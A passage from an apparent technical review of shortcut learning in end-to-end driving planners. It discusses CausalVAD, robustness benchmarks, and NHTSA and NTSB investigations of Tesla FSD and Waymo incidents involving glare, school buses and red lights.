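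That last comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem because it compares a maximum with an average. Each frame contained roughly 40 irrelevant objects, and the largest of 40 small numbers is usually well above their mean. A comparison with the most influential relevant road user would have been fairer.

Deleting the flagged objects barely changed the usual scores. Path error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 m and the collision rate from 0% to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues conclude that path error does not measure what a planner relies on, which fits the earlier findings about ego status. However, both scores did get slightly worse, and the stability score rose only from 0.887 to 0.896. Real frames also have no labels to show whether the deleted objects were irrelevant, and the researchers had to use the circular check on them.

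CADET evaluates only the objects that the planner's detector finds, one at a time and without using earlier frames. It would miss a shortcut based on the car's own speed, or one that depends weakly on each of many objects.

Its definition of relevance also leaves out some objects that drivers must legally respond to. A school bus stopped on the far side of an undivided road is stationary and outside the car's path, so π and τ are both zero, and so is ρ. In Texas, for example, drivers must stop for such a bus when its stop signals are on. A planner that correctly stopped would appear to be using a shortcut, and the repair would remove the planner's reason for stopping.

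### Subtracting the context

*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is designed to remove shortcuts during training. Its motivating example is that other cars often brake at junctions, so a planner may learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one. The planner may also react too slowly to a car braking elsewhere.

The standard statistical correction for such a context is the backdoor adjustment:

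P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, z) P(z)

where Y is the plan, S is the scene and the sum runs over contexts z. Suppose S means that the car ahead is braking. Of the scenes where that happens, 80% are at junctions, but only 20% of all scenes are. The expert slows down in 95% of the junction cases and 75% of the others. The ordinary probability of slowing is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91. The adjusted probability weights the contexts by how common they are overall, which gives 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.79.

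Nobody has a list of the contexts that matter in real driving, so Tang and colleagues construct a substitute. They run a trained VAD planner over the training data, collect its features for objects, map elements and the movements of road users, and sort these into 10, 3 and 6 clusters. Then they train a new planner from scratch with the cluster centres held fixed. For each list of features, the network estimates the part that the clusters can predict and subtracts some of it:

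clean features = features − gate × predictable part

The gate is a set of learned numbers between 0 and 1. A similar step corrects the scores the planner uses to classify objects and map elements.

This relies on the assumptions that a network's features are roughly the sum of a causal part and a context part, and that scores can be averaged before they are turned into probabilities, instead of averaging the probabilities themselves. Tang and colleagues describe the result as an approximation of the adjustment, "rather than a rigorous mathematical proof of causal identifiability".

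The clusters also may not represent contexts. The researchers chose 10 object clusters because nuScenes has 10 object categories, so a cluster might just represent "bus" or "pedestrian", and subtracting it could remove useful information. Detection improved slightly, so any loss can't have been large. Spencer and colleagues' objection to the word "confounder" applies here too, since the planner can see the junction. The problem might equally be that the recordings contain too few empty junctions.

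### Bias and noise

Tang and colleagues tested CausalVAD against VAD-tiny, the small version of VAD that they built it on. They compared the two on turns, which are rare in nuScenes, then falsified the car's speed and added noise to the features for road users or the map.

| nuScenes test | VAD-tiny path error | VAD-tiny collisions | CausalVAD path error | CausalVAD collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
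| All scenes | 0.74 m | 0.44% | 0.54 m | 0.11% |
| Turns only | 1.07 m | 0.29% | 0.69 m | 0.19% |
| Speed halved | 3.80 m | 0.99% | 2.84 m | 0.29% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.94 m | 4.02% | 4.80 m | 1.20% |
| Speed set to 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 11.62% | 6.01 m | 5.19% |
| Heavy noise, road users | 0.98 m | 1.87% | 0.63 m | 0.38% |
| Heavy noise, map | 2.35 m | 2.37% | 0.86 m | 0.49% |

CausalVAD did better than VAD-tiny in every row, but it also started from a lower error. Setting the speed to zero multiplied the path error by 9.4 for VAD-tiny and 8.9 for CausalVAD, so their reliance on speed barely differed in this test. The gap was much clearer at 100 m/s, where the factors were 25 and 11. Tang and colleagues say in the supplement that VAD-tiny had no ego-status input, which is hard to reconcile with a test that changes its speed. The speed may have entered through the scene encoder, where Li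 and colleagues found it in the official VAD.

The noise tests are weaker evidence about causes. Adding noise to the features for road users corrupts both misleading cues and information about real hazards, such as a pedestrian the car should brake for. A planner that ignored other road users entirely would be perfectly stable in this test. To show that a planner relies on the right objects, a test also has to change a real hazard and check that the plan changes in response.

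### Rare scenes and misleading scenes

Some recent benchmarks collect rare events instead of constructing them. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) contains 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours in total, of situations with a frequency below 0.03%. If that figure refers to driving time, finding 12 hours of them takes at least 40,000 hours of ordinary driving. The test is still open-loop, but raters marked the paths they preferred, and a planner scores well if its path is close to one of these, even if the recorded driver did something else.

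Not every rare scene is a conflict case. A planner may fail on a rare scene because its cameras or detector missed something, because the training data had nothing similar, or because it relied on a familiar cue that was misleading in that scene. All three causes can produce the same bad path and score. The first is likely if the detector reports no object where there is one. To test for the third, researchers need two versions of the scene that differ only in the suspected cue. If the planner produces different plans for the two versions, it was using the cue.

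The same limit applies to Bench2Drive, the closed-loop CARLA benchmark. CausalVAD completed 19.4% of its routes, compared with 14.2% for VAD-tiny and 48.6% for DriveMoE, a planner developed for closed-loop driving. According to the supplement, Tang and colleagues trained CausalVAD only on nuScenes, so it had no training on CARLA's artificial images or traffic. Lack of suitable training data, rather than remaining shortcuts, could therefore explain much of its failure rate. When they set the speed reading to zero, success fell to 4.5% for CausalVAD and 2.3% for VAD-tiny. Both planners therefore relied on the speed reading, but they failed most routes even when it was correct.

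Nguyen and colleagues traced some Bench2Drive failures to a shortcut in which the car heads straight for the next route point. They could not have identified this cause from the benchmark score alone. Their evidence came from watching how the cars steered and from redesigning the planner.

### Lead vehicles lost in glare

Investigators of crashes on public roads have to weigh the same three explanations with far less access to the model. In the United States, the main public documents on these crashes come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can open an investigation and press a manufacturer to recall vehicles.

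NHTSA has investigated Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based system that drives while a person supervises. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) counts nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare. FSD did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a newer version of its poor-visibility detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the next stage.

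The record suggests a missed detection. FSD may also have kept going because it inferred from its own steady speed that the road was clear, but the document contains no evidence for or against that.

### Stopped school buses

In the best-documented case, on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an evaluation based on this one incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

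If a failure occurs on average once every 500,000 miles, a 100,000-mile test drive has an 82% chance of missing it, while a fleet that drives about 2 million miles a week will have about four such failures each week.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, from December 2025, covers 3,067 vehicles and traced failures to wait for school buses to a software release of 20 August 2025. The software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Afterward, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025.

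This explanation describes a wrong prediction and a wrong order of priorities. A misleading cue, perhaps one that usually accompanies a bus waiting to move, could have caused the wrong prediction. But the report doesn't describe the prediction's inputs or how much of the system Waymo had trained on recorded driving, so it can't show whether a shortcut was involved.

A later incident, described in the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), had a different immediate trigger. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the opposite side of the road. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop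 arms.

Three other cars had already passed the bus when the Waymo car sent its query, and a fourth passed before the response arrived. Moving traffic could mislead a model or a person about a stop signal, but the preliminary account contains no evidence that it influenced either in this case. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarises the agency's filing. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, and the query will examine whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

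That majority does not show that the fix failed. The faulty release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, only about two months before the fix was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. More incidents could therefore have happened after the fix even if the rate per mile fell. The public filing gives no total count, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

### Red lights and railway crossings

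The FSD incidents that most resemble a known shortcut are those in which the car ran a red light. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) is an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas, opened after 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction against a red light. At least some of these cars appear to have stopped completely before entering.

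Biswas and colleagues saw a CARLA model do the same when opposing traffic began to move. But NHTSA's account doesn't describe what the surrounding traffic was doing. Some drivers complained that FSD had displayed the wrong colour for the signal, which would be a detection error. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so something about that place probably contributed, perhaps the position of the lights, a map error or a misleading cue. Tesla has since taken action there, but the document doesn't specify what the company changed.

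The same investigation covers railway crossings. NHTSA's opening document lists them among the places where violations might occur but does not count any incidents there. In December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) included signal and marking violations at crossings in the agency's definition of the alleged defect. The agency had 62 complaints by then. Neither document gives a cause for any violation at a crossing.

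The same letter asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline should include how FSD classified each signal, whether that classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what FSD planned to do. Electrek (2026) reported that the deadline for the crash data had moved from 19 January to 9 March 2026.

Such timelines could separate missed detections from wrong decisions. If FSD had classified a red light as green, the error arose before planning. If it had correctly classified the light as red but planned to go anyway, a shortcut would be one possible explanation. Tesla could check whether other traffic was the cue by replaying the recording with the other cars removed.
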